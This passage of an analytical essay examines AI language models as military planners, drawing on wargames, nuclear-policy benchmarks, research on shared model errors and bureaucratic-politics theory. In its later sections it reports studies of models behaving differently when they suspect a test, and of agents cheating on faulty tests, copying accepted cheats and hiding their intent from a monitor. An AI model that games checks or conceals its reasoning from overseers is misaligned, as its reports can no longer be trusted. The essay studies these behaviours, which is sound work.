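choices per simulation. A player choosing at random would attack civilian targets about 42 times, since they account for five of the 30 actions. Even Llama did so less than a tenth as often. All three models therefore leaned strongly away from attacking civilians, and they differed in how often the lean failed. That is still a serious difference to a commander who might receive one of the failures.

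Drinkall adapted the setup from a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, in which five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, acted for invented nations. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated early, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common overall, but most of the models occasionally chose extreme violence, including nuclear weapons. A 2025 study found much the same in 12 newer models. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues ran a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China and found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. That comparison with people is valuable because most of the later tests lack one.

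Later benchmarks replaced the wargames with thousands of short questions, which makes models easier to compare. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 400 scenarios written by experts, each with two or three responses to choose from. Putting different countries into the scenarios produced 66,473 questions. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in military planners.

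The seven models differed significantly only on escalation. Qwen2 72B and the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models recommended force most often, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the most restrained. The smaller Llama chose force at a 26 percent higher rate than the larger one, which has nearly nine times as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Meta trained the two in much the same way, so a model's tendencies can apparently depend on its size as well as its training data.

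The 2026 benchmark, by several of the same researchers, covered nuclear policy. Its 151 scenarios became 9,514 prompts once the team had inserted different countries and added sentences, and eight models answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses. How much the models differed depended on the kind of decision:

| Decision | Pairs of models that differed significantly (of 28) | Prompts on which all five answers agreed |
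|---|---|---|
| How far to escalate a crisis | 27 | 43% |
| Whether to cooperate on arms control | 10 | 65% |
| How strongly to oppose another state's nuclear program | 5 | 63% |
| Whether to seek nuclear weapons | 0 | 99% |

In crises, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in between 8 percent (ERNIE) and 23 percent (GLM) of their responses. Both of these models come from Chinese developers, so the developer's country doesn't explain the gap. Nearly all of the nuclear responses were threats, and every model chose to use a nuclear weapon less than 2 percent of the time.

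### One model on unlike problems

Most of the evidence suggests that a planner that is cautious in border disputes will not necessarily be cautious about everything else. In the 2026 benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in crises, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. GLM and Gemini 3.1 Pro both declined about 70 percent of the time, but only GLM was also among the most forceful in crises. Gemini was the model most likely to choose no escalation and also the most likely to choose nuclear use.

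Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, found a sharper reversal within a single kind of problem. Three models played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight and used at least tactical nuclear weapons in every game. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, such as one about a regime's survival, so higher stakes may explain some of the change.

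Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, but the slightly later Claude model in the benchmark never chose to use nuclear weapons. Reading only one of these studies would give a staff a very misleading idea of what to expect from Claude.

The two versions of Claude did share one tendency, which was never to choose the most violent option on their lists. That option was nuclear use in the benchmark and all-out nuclear war in the games. Payne thinks Claude learned this limit in training, because the other two models went past it. But GPT-5.2 did so only when the game replaced its choice with a more violent one, which the game occasionally did to simulate accidents. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, but only once. This is weak evidence that Claude learned the limit in training, and it can't show whether text, rewards or rules held Claude back.

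The models may also lean away from whichever option is the most extreme on the list. The 2025 benchmark offers some support for this, since all seven models became less likely to recommend a major intervention when they could choose a smaller one. Gemini 1.5 Pro told the United States and Britain to use force more than half the time when the only alternative was not using it, but it mostly chose to threaten force once that was an option. Threatening first is often sensible, so this doesn't prove a tendency to pick the middle option. A better test would add an even more violent option and see whether the recommendation moved toward it. If it did, anyone who controlled the list could steer the planner, as in Kissinger's joke about being offered nuclear war, present policy and surrender.

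Differences in what models recommend to different countries are hard to classify. In the 2025 benchmark, the models generally recommended more force to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia. In the nuclear benchmark, they chose nuclear options least often for the United States (about 10 percent) and most often for North Korea (31 percent). These results are compatible, because a country can be quick to use bombers but slow to threaten nuclear war. The differences may not be tendencies in the strict sense, since the country is part of the problem and some governments do rely on early nuclear threats. In a sample of the models' explanations, a quarter of those for China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

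### Answers that different models share

Models can differ in how much force they choose and still pass over the same options. In Payne's games, the list of options included eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender. The models made about 650 choices, many of them while losing, and none picked a concession. The most accommodating action they took was to return to the starting position, which they did 45 times.

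This may be the most worrying result for option sets, since a concession over Turkey helped to end the missile crisis. Payne suggests that training may make giving in harder to learn than escalating, or that the models reason as if any concession would ruin their reputation. However, every game ended with one winner, so conceding may have been a bad move. Models did propose bargains in the nuclear benchmark. When its researchers reran some arms-control questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice, models took it in 14 of 24 responses, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. Models can evidently think of a bargain, but it is less clear whether they propose one while losing a confrontation.

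AI planners may also weigh the same facts in similar ways. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to imagine leading a country and to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. Each question described five factors as low or high: the chance of success, public support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times. The chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models, and civilian victims had the largest effect on those of the other three. If planners rank courses of action in the same way, switching to another company's model may not change which course they rank first.

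Agreement among models isn't always a fault. In the nuclear benchmark, every model advised against seeking nuclear weapons at least 99 percent of the time, which may just be good advice. A shared answer is evidence of a shared tendency only if a well-informed person could reasonably have answered differently, and that is hard to judge without experts' answers to the same questions.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports a study of more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests, each with many good answers. Individual models repeated themselves, and different companies' models gave very similar responses, sometimes using the same phrases. If the same is true of military plans, a headquarters that consulted three vendors' models would get much less variety than it would from three independent searches.

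Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reexamined three of the study's central results. Their analysis contradicted the study's best-known example, that models asked for a metaphor about time nearly all gave one of the same two. They also objected that the study had compared answers to one request with answers to unrelated requests. Two essays about Cuba will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe, whoever writes them. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, and they did not claim to have settled whether the problem is real. They found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, which is encouraging for a staff that can't retrain its planner.

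Shared mistakes would matter more than shared phrases. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers later became known. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. Possible causes include overlapping training text and similar methods of rewarding answers. Some models may also have seen some of the outcomes in training.

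The correlation overstates how alike the models are. The error on each question was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If one forecaster always answered 30 percent and another always answered 60, their errors would have a correlation of exactly 1, because only the outcomes would vary, even though the two never agreed. Any group of forecasters, including people, will also share some error when events surprise them all. The useful comparison would be with the correlation among people who answered the same 568 questions.

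*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a similar point about questions of unequal difficulty. If two models are right with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their answers are independent, they should both be right or both be wrong with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

For two models that are each right 70 percent of the time, this is 0.58. But suppose that half the questions are easy, and each model gets 95 percent of them right, while half are hard, and each gets 45 percent. The models are still right 70 percent of the time overall, but they now match on

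(0.905 + 0.505) / 2 = 0.705

or about 70 percent of the questions, without influencing each other or sharing anything. An analyst who forgot about difficulty would conclude that they agreed too much.

The evidence that AI models will produce similar military options is therefore only suggestive. Nearly every pair of models in the nuclear benchmark differed over escalation, so a commander who consulted a second model could well get a different recommendation on how much force to use, but there is less reason to expect a different kind of option.

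### Choosing from someone else's list

Most of these experiments test how a model chooses among options, whereas a planner's main job is to list them. The options a model picks can differ from the ones it would propose. It might pick a blockade whenever one is listed but never propose one itself. It might also list a concession among five options even though it would never pick it as the best.

The researchers' lists of options also affect the results. Half of Drinkall's 30 actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. The nuclear benchmark had no options for sending private signals, consulting allies or asking for more information, which are among the first things a cautious adviser might suggest.

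The "None of the above" check was meant to measure this problem. Across all four kinds of decision, models rejected the list in 40 of 136 responses, or 29 percent, and wrote their own recommendation. They mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them. For 28 of the 40, at least one of two expert readers matched the proposal to the answer the model usually gave in the main test. This suggests the lists didn't badly distort the models' choices. It is weaker evidence about what the models would have written without a list, because they had already read it and may have stayed near it, as a staff that starts from the plan on file tends to do.

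*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) comes closer to open-ended work. In it, models reasoned in their own words about the early stages of that year's war in the Middle East, using only the information available at each point. They were generally more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics with many ambiguous actors. The models were explaining and forecasting events rather than writing options, but the pattern resembles Schub's finding that presidential advisers could describe an enemy's forces more confidently than its politics. If AI planners share this weakness, their military options may be detailed and their political ones vague, even if their training gave them no preference for force.

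### Reruns, wording and the suspicion of a test

The instability of the answers makes many apparent tendencies doubtful. On only 43 percent of the crisis prompts in the nuclear benchmark did a model give the same answer five times. DeepSeek had one of the highest rates of nuclear threats, but 78 percent of its nuclear answers came from prompts to which it also gave non-nuclear ones. Suppose that a model picks a nuclear option one time in five on a certain prompt. The chance that it does so at least once in five runs is

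1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67

so one researcher could run the prompt once and call the model restrained, while another ran it five times and found a nuclear threat.

Inconsistency is a flaw in an adviser who has to recommend one course of action, but it may be useful in a planner that writes many. A staff that ran the same request 50 times and kept every distinct answer would see options that a perfectly consistent model would never produce. The staff would also get more bad options, and would have to read all of the answers.

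The wording of a prompt can also change a model's answers. In the nuclear benchmark, adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points, but had no significant effect on five of the eight models. Chupilkin found a larger and much more consistent effect from a single sentence. Half of that experiment's 12,800 questions began with a statement that the model was being tested for "alignment with human values". With that statement, the average willingness to start a war fell from 20.7 to 7.3 out of 100. It fell for all 20 models, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro it fell from 26.8 to almost zero.

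The sentence also changed what the scores depended on. After a correction for the lower scores, the effect of a high chance of success fell by about 30 percent and that of public support by half. Because the effect of civilian victims hardly changed, it was now the largest for 12 of the 20 models, while the chance of success still had the largest effect on the other eight. So the models responded less to reasons for war, but they did not become more sensitive to the harms of war in general, since military deaths and economic damage had less effect than before.

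Chupilkin doesn't conclude that the models were pretending. The sentence mentions human values, so a model could reasonably read it as a request for a humane answer. If scores also fell when models were told that they were being tested for military effectiveness, the cause would more likely be the mention of a test than the mention of human values.

Models may also notice a test without being told about it. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which investigators used tools that read a model's internal states. In 43 percent of the transcripts, they found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5 was 32 percent. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving almost no indication of how the model's behavior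 changed, or in which direction. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening.

This also casts doubt on the baseline figures. A request for a number between 0 and 100 on whether to start a war doesn't look much like a real order from a headquarters. If some of Chupilkin's models responded as if to a test even without the extra sentence, the average of 20.7 may be lower than it would be with a real commander. Researchers could check by placing the same choice inside the ordinary paperwork of a long planning task, where a model would have less reason to treat it as a test.

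## Whether training plays the part of organizational interest

An Air Force officer may sincerely recommend bombing without thinking about budgets, because his service recruited, taught and promoted him in ways that made bombing look like the answer. If training does something similar to a language model, an AI planner could narrow a leader's options much as a self-interested service does, even though the model has no budget to protect or promotion to hope for.

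Few writers have applied Allison or Halperin to this question. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence Meets Bureaucratic Politics* (2019) uses both to explain why bureaucracies have trouble adopting AI, but doesn't discuss what an AI system would recommend. Pozniak and Sania's *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) cites both only in passing. They screened nearly 80,000 papers and identified only 12 on evaluating AI for foreign policy. Chivvis and Kavanagh's *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (2024) comes closest, considering how an AI adviser might shift influence among government departments. None of these works tests whether a model's tendencies could take the place of a service's interests, so the comparison has to rest on experiments designed for other purposes.

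### Five premises

An organizational interest explains a set of options if five things are true of it:

1. It is stable from one crisis to the next.
2. It leans one way, toward some kinds of option and away from others.
3. It does not depend on the problem at hand.
4. It serves something the organization can gain or lose, such as money or missions.
5. The organization's members defend it when someone challenges it.

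A training-derived tendency that met all five conditions would play the same part as an interest. A tendency that was only stable, one-sided and independent of the problem would still distort the list of options, but it would be easier to correct because nobody would fight to keep it.

### How steady a model's preferences are

Researchers disagree about whether models have stable preferences. Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes. The choices fitted systems of values that were more coherent in larger models and persisted when the questions were translated into seven languages. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, considered such tests too mild, because people usually give a model a task rather than a bare question. They had five models make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or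 a video blog script, and also with no task, and collected more than 1.2 million answers.

The models ranked 50 outcomes in broadly the same order despite these changes. But the rates at which a model would trade one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. No published experiment has tested whether AI military planners behave in the same way. If they do, a planner might always prefer a quick victory to a slow one, but the losses it would accept to get one could depend on whether the user had asked for a briefing or a staff study.

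In a second experiment, the models compared 15 countries on matters such as which had the more interesting culture. The comparisons differed significantly between two writing tasks in 37 percent of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task and the smallest Llama model was the least, so a more capable planner will not necessarily be more consistent. The changes were orderly, however, as all five models' preferences shifted toward the Global South, broadly the poorer countries, when they wrote a video script. Someone who tested a planner on enough kinds of staff work could probably learn how its preferences change.

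There is somewhat better evidence that models lean in one direction. Payne's models never chose a concession, even when they were losing. Training on people's preferences also seems to push copies of a model toward the same answers. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) compared the same models before and after this training. The correlation between the errors of two copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for a larger one. The questions were factual and had two possible answers, so the result shows that training can narrow a model's answers, but not that it narrows them toward force. The benchmarks also show that a model can be cautious about one kind of decision and not another. Betts found a similar pattern in officers, who were no keener than civilians to intervene but were keener to escalate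 afterward.

The requirement that an interest not depend on the problem is too strict. The Air Force has more at stake in a crisis where it might fly than in one about fishing rights, so we should expect its advice to change with what it could gain or lose. In the experiments by Trhlik and colleagues, the model's preferences changed with the kind of document it was writing. This is poor evidence of an interest, because the kind of document doesn't affect what any organization gains or loses.

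There is better evidence that habits learned on one problem can carry over to others. Anthropic found that models that had learned reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, went on to misbehave in unrelated tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, report some of the same effect outside Anthropic's own training system. A planner could therefore carry a habit learned in one kind of exercise into a very different crisis.

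### Nothing to gain, and little resistance

No published experiment shows a model favoring a military option because the model would gain from it. Mazeika and colleagues found that some of the models they tested valued their own well-being above that of people, but Trhlik and colleagues found that choices about self-preservation were among those that depended most on the task. Even a model that consistently valued its own survival would have no obvious reason to prefer an air strike to a blockade.

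Training does reward some answers over others, but a learner can acquire a lean from past rewards without having anything at stake now. Bendor and Hammond give the example of an administrator who chooses between two methods, *x* and *y*, and becomes likelier to repeat a method when it succeeds and less likely when it fails. If *x* succeeds with probability *p* and *y* with probability *q*, and successes and failures have equal weight, in the long run he will use *x* in this proportion of cases:

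(1 − *q*) / [(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)]

Suppose a military planner's superiors approve 80 percent of the air strikes he proposes and 60 percent of the blockades. If he learns to repeat what gets approved, he will end up proposing air strikes more often than blockades, even if he doesn't care which service does the work. Training a language model is far more complicated, but it also makes rewarded answers more likely. Any resulting preference for one kind of option remains after the developer stops training the model and sells it.

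Models also seem to give up their tendencies much more easily than services give up missions. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), two simple, non-technical changes substantially reduced escalation in a wargame in which models had earlier tended to escalate. Models tend to agree with the views their users express, which makes a planner easy to correct but can also remove useful disagreement. A president who hints that he dislikes blockades may get a list without one, where a stubborn admiral would have objected.

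One line of research suggests the opposite. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an experiment in which developers used a monitor to catch cheating and made its verdict part of the training reward. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intention. From outside, this looks like an agency protecting a favorite program from an inspector. More likely, training removed only the cheating that the monitor could see. Either way, a staff trying to change a planner would face much the same difficulty.

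### A repertoire or an interest

The evidence so far fits Model II, which is about routines, better than Model III, which is about bargaining. On the Model II reading, training gives a planner something like a stored repertoire. Developers prepare it before the crisis from examples and scenarios they choose, and the planner works best on problems that resemble them. Canter similarly observes that bureaucratic and automated office processes both perform best when the work is predictable and data is plentiful. The Model II reading also explains why the user can't fix everything in a week. Although users can reword a request in seconds, only someone with access to the model can retrain it.

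The word "repertoire" is partly misleading for a general language model, because a model that omitted a blockade from its list can usually write a plan for one when asked, whereas a navy that has never practiced a landing can't carry one out tomorrow. The model is limited mostly in which options it proposes unprompted. In Allison's argument, too, this was the kind of limit a leader could do most about.

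There is a reasonable case for calling the tendency an interest. In Halperin's account, the Air Force could favor bombers because it promoted people who believed in them, even if no general calculated what a war would do for his budget. Training similarly keeps some patterns and discards others, and a model that passes a faulty test by cheating resembles an agency that raises its internal scores without getting better at its mission. If a planner's lists look as though it wants something, a theory of interests might predict them well even if it doesn't.

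A theory based on organizational interest needs to identify who benefits. An Air Force general's belief in air power helps the Air Force, which is why it keeps promoting officers who share that belief. An AI planner's lean toward air strikes, if it helps anyone, helps the service that chose the training material or the company that wants its contract renewed, not the planner. An analyst could predict the lean from the interests of the service or the company without assuming that the model has interests of its own.

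### Missiles on an island

Suppose that an air force tunes a planner on its own manuals and the records of its past campaigns. A foreign power then puts missiles on an island, and an officer asks the planner for ways to remove them. It returns four options:

1. a strike on the missile sites;
2. a strike on the missile sites, air defenses and airfields;
3. a longer air campaign that also destroys depots and barracks, to prepare for a landing;
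4. "naval or diplomatic measures".

This looks very much like the work of an air force protecting its missions. The first three options have targets, aircraft and timings, while the fourth is a phrase with too little detail for any president to order it. The target list also grows from the missiles to include the airfields, as it did in October 1962.

An AI planner can favor air strikes even if nobody involved was thinking about budgets. Air force manuals usually recommend winning control of the air first, so the planner includes strikes on airfields. Campaign records describe strikes in detail and give the planner plenty of material on timings and weapons. They contain little about stopping ships or negotiating, so those options stay vague. A self-interested staff produces the same imbalance by working hardest on the options it prefers.

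Unlike a historian studying a human staff, the officer can investigate the cause by running the planner again. The simplest check is to repeat the request 100 times. If a properly developed blockade appears in 15 of the lists, its absence from the original list was partly bad luck. If it never appears, the planner probably produces one less than 3 percent of the time, because an option with a 3 percent chance on each run would be missing from all 100 only about one time in 20:

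0.97^100 ≈ 0.05

The officer should also ask the planner directly for a blockade plan. If it writes a good one, it was able to plan a blockade but hadn't considered one.

To find out whether the manuals are responsible, the developer can tune another copy of the original model on a similar amount of naval doctrine. If this copy offers three kinds of blockade and "air measures", the doctrine used to tune each copy caused its lean. If both copies offer mainly air strikes, the cause is probably either the original model's training text or the request itself. An order to "remove" missiles may suggest destroying them, so the officer could instead ask how to stop the missiles from threatening the country.

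The officer can also keep the same model and library and change only the service named in the request. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* reports a similar test with countries, in which the models' advice on escalation changed with the country named. If the options change from air strikes to blockades when "Air Force" becomes "Navy", the planner has probably learned what each service tends to prefer and is supplying it. It could have learned this from the many histories of rivalry between services, including those by Allison and Halperin.

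A harder test would add a sentence about what the service stands to gain. In half the runs, the officer would tell the planner that Congress plans to cut the budget of any service without a leading part in the operation, and in the other half that Congress has already settled the budgets. The forces, training and evidence would be identical, so a consistent difference between the lists would be the closest thing to an organizational interest one could find in a planner. The officer would need to try several wordings, since models can react to small changes that have nothing to do with money.

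None of this was possible with the staff of October 1962. Nobody could replace General Sweeney's air force career with one on destroyers and see whether his advice about the missiles changed. Even asking a staff the same question twice is a poor experiment, because the officers remember their first answer and wonder what was wrong with it.

Historians have an advantage in that people sometimes reveal their motives. The notes of the Joint Chiefs' meetings record their worry about being blamed for a failed strike. An AI planner's explanation of its own list is less useful evidence, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what affected its answer. Outsiders also can't run these tests on the planners that matter most, since governments keep them secret.

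### Who chose the manuals

Swapping the doctrine could show that air force manuals caused the planner's bias, but not why the air force used only its own manuals. Perhaps it had only those on hand, or perhaps someone realized that a planner with a good knowledge of blockades would make the navy look more useful. In the second case, the planner's options in a crisis would reflect the interests of the people who chose the manuals.

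Chivvis and Kavanagh reached a similar conclusion after asking technology and regional experts to work through an invented crisis in which China blockaded Taiwan. They argue that AI systems will probably reflect their developers' biases, even if nobody intends it, and that the department that builds and owns the system could gain influence. The Defense Department has more money for this than the State Department, so the best AI adviser may well be a military one. This is a workshop's judgment, not an experimental result. But it fits Schub's finding that diplomats and defense officials know different things, because a planner built by the Pentagon would presumably reflect what defense officials know.

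The experts in the workshop wanted to know how the hypothetical assistant worked before they trusted its courses of action, and to compare its advice with that of the people around the table. But one of them likened having an AI system at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger there. Chivvis and Kavanagh think a system could widen the options if its users ask it to challenge their favorite plan, or narrow them if everyone is afraid to contradict it.

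The timing of procurement may make this route especially important. War on the Rocks says bureaucratic politics matters more when there is no immediate crisis, when agencies are formulating or carrying out policy, when career employees make the decisions, and when agencies are competing for scarce resources. It matters less in decisions about using force, because these get the president's attention. Choosing an AI planner and its training material meets all four of the conditions for strong influence. Years later, a president may have firm control over a crisis but still be choosing from options shaped by a procurement contract that has since been forgotten.

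The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of manuals. Models differ in their attacks on civilian targets, and Drinkall concludes from this that choosing a model means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. The officials who sign the contract may think they are only buying software. If air force officers grade the planner's output, a supplier that wants the air force to renew its contract has a reason to reward the options those officers like, even if no one in the company has a view about air power.

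I know of no public evidence that a service has chosen training material to protect its missions.

An air force has its own manuals, its own clearances and no authority over the navy's files. In many cases, this is enough to explain why it proposes its own options. Its response to the navy freely offering its doctrine would be a better clue to whether organizational interest is involved.

For now, people do most of this work. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes American military AI as mostly narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. It credits these tools with making air strikes on Iran faster and larger, but says they haven't brought strategic success. It blames entrenched culture and slow bureaucracy for holding back wider use. In such a system, service interests can still affect the options through officers, as well as through the software.

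### Five services and one model

Rivalry between services can help a president because the Air Force and the Navy each know things the other doesn't, and each has a reason to point out flaws in the other's plan. If both rely on the same AI model, they keep their rival interests but lose some of their separate knowledge.

Five planners that each have a 0.3 chance of finding a missing option are like five human staffs: the chance that at least one finds it is about 0.83 if they search independently and 0.30 if they always succeed or fail together. In between, let *s* be the proportion of searches in which all five share a single result. The chance is then

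*s* × 0.3 + (1 − *s*) × 0.83

If they share a result 60 percent of the time, this comes to about 0.51, which is what two independent planners would achieve. Adding more planners of the same kind hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would reach only 0.18 + 0.40, or 0.58.

The 60 percent is invented, but *s* is also the correlation between any two planners' successes, and researchers have measured something similar. Begin and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.70 between the errors of agents running the same small model, and about 0.40 between those of different models. Putting these numbers into the formula gives:

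| How the planners search | Correlation | Chance that at least one of five finds the option |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0 | 0.83 |
| With different models | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| With copies of one model | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| With one shared result | 1 | 0.30 |

The middle rows are only illustrations, because answering factual questions is very different from coming up with a blockade as an option. Some of the correlation also comes from hard questions that any group would tend to get wrong, as *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* points out.

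Begin and colleagues also express the loss as an effective number of independent forecasters. For *n* agents whose errors have a correlation of *ρ*, it is

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

Ten agents with a correlation of 0.70 are worth about 1.4 independent ones, and adding more agents cannot raise the figure above 1/0.70, or 1.43. In a simulated betting market, ten copies of a model were right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than one copy alone, which was right 70.2 percent of the time.

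Each service might still be right to choose the shared model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a scoring rule can look best to every organization that uses it and still leave them collectively worse off, because they all fail together. A navy comparing products would see only how its own planner performs, and would have no reason to count what the president loses when the air force buys the same model.

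A shared model could be good enough to make up for this. One planner with a 0.9 chance of finding the option is more likely to find it than five independent planners with a 0.3 chance each. But the president would need some way of knowing the model was that good. Agreement among the services would no longer be evidence, because their lists would all come from the same model, though five similar lists might still look like independent confirmation.

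Buying models from different companies helps, but perhaps less than buyers expect. According to Begin and colleagues, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found widespread shared errors among more than 350 models, and the problem was worse among more capable models. Governments also don't disclose which models they use. Pozniak and Sania warn that this secrecy makes it hard to tell how many ministries and allies depend on the same few systems. They also warn that a ministry whose data runs through one vendor's software may find it hard to leave that vendor.

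Giving copies of one model different roles is a cheaper remedy than buying five models. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of one model roles such as skeptic or subject expert, the correlation between the copies' errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44 without any loss of accuracy. A headquarters could similarly tell one copy to plan as an admiral and another as a diplomat. The planner's tendency to adapt to a label would be useful if it produced options nobody else had offered.

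### Habits that spread between agents

A service's culture survives because new members learn it from old ones. If AI planners could pick up habits from one another this way, a group of them might acquire a tendency that no developer had put there. The best evidence comes from Vaid, whose 17 experiments used about 20,000 agents and six commercial models. The experiments were about cheating on programming problems, so they bear on military planning only indirectly.

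Each problem came with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade code designed to get past the test, but agents could report the fault or submit honest code that failed. In one experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each teammate's code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw cheating code accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

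Approval strongly affected how often agents cheated. When the record showed the same cheat but added that an audit had reversed its acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. With no example to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when one sentence told them that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without the sentence. Rejection did not prevent all later cheating. An AI reviewer turned down all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that saw the cheats in the record still cheated.

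A cheat in the record could encourage more cheating by seeming to permit it, but it also supplies a working method, which is useful when every honest solution fails. Military plans could be copied for similar reasons. If several planners share an archive that marks which courses of action the commander approved, one approved air strike could become the pattern for the next ten, either because approval shows what the headquarters wants or because a finished plan is easy to adapt. A file of rejected plans might have some of the same effect.

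The habit could outlive the record, but it didn't last as an organization's culture does. When agents moved to a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70 percent of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat broke the rule, compared with 32 percent of those whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. To remove most of the habit, a staff would therefore have to start fresh copies of its planners as well as clear the archive, which is still much easier than replacing a generation of bomber pilots. The habit carried over even less in networks of 256 agents, where no code had a label. A single planted cheat spread from neighbor to neighbor until 30 percent of agents were cheating, but when the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

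Agents were harder to correct when the record had marked the cheat as accepted. After a message in the team chat named the faulty test and the rule, 82 percent of these agents still cheated, compared with 20 percent when the record carried no label. This looks a little like a group defending its habits, though no agent had to argue for them. In a separate experiment, a message from the cheater endorsing the cheat made no difference. In another, a second warning cut the number of cheaters from 12 of 80 to 2. Models also differed sharply, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

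Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but agents at Google DeepMind started cheating without a planted example. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes 100 agents working together on 71 open problems and sharing a library of every successful submission. One agent found a flaw in the evaluation system, and the exploit spread through the library and later through messages. DeepMind wrote that, without outside intervention, some agents were reluctant at first but gave in to competitive pressure, while others objected to the cheating. Competition for a score is closer to an organizational interest than anything in the experiments on single models. However, this was only one run, and Anthropic acknowledges that very little is known about how agents behave together.

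Cheating is also easier to detect than a preference for air strikes, which breaks no rule. To test for a shared preference, researchers could give one group of AI planners an archive in which a commander had approved an air strike, and another group an archive in which a commander had approved a blockade. Both groups would then list options for an unrelated crisis. If the lists still differed after the researchers removed the archives and started fresh copies of the planners, the groups would have acquired something more like a service's culture than a file of old plans.
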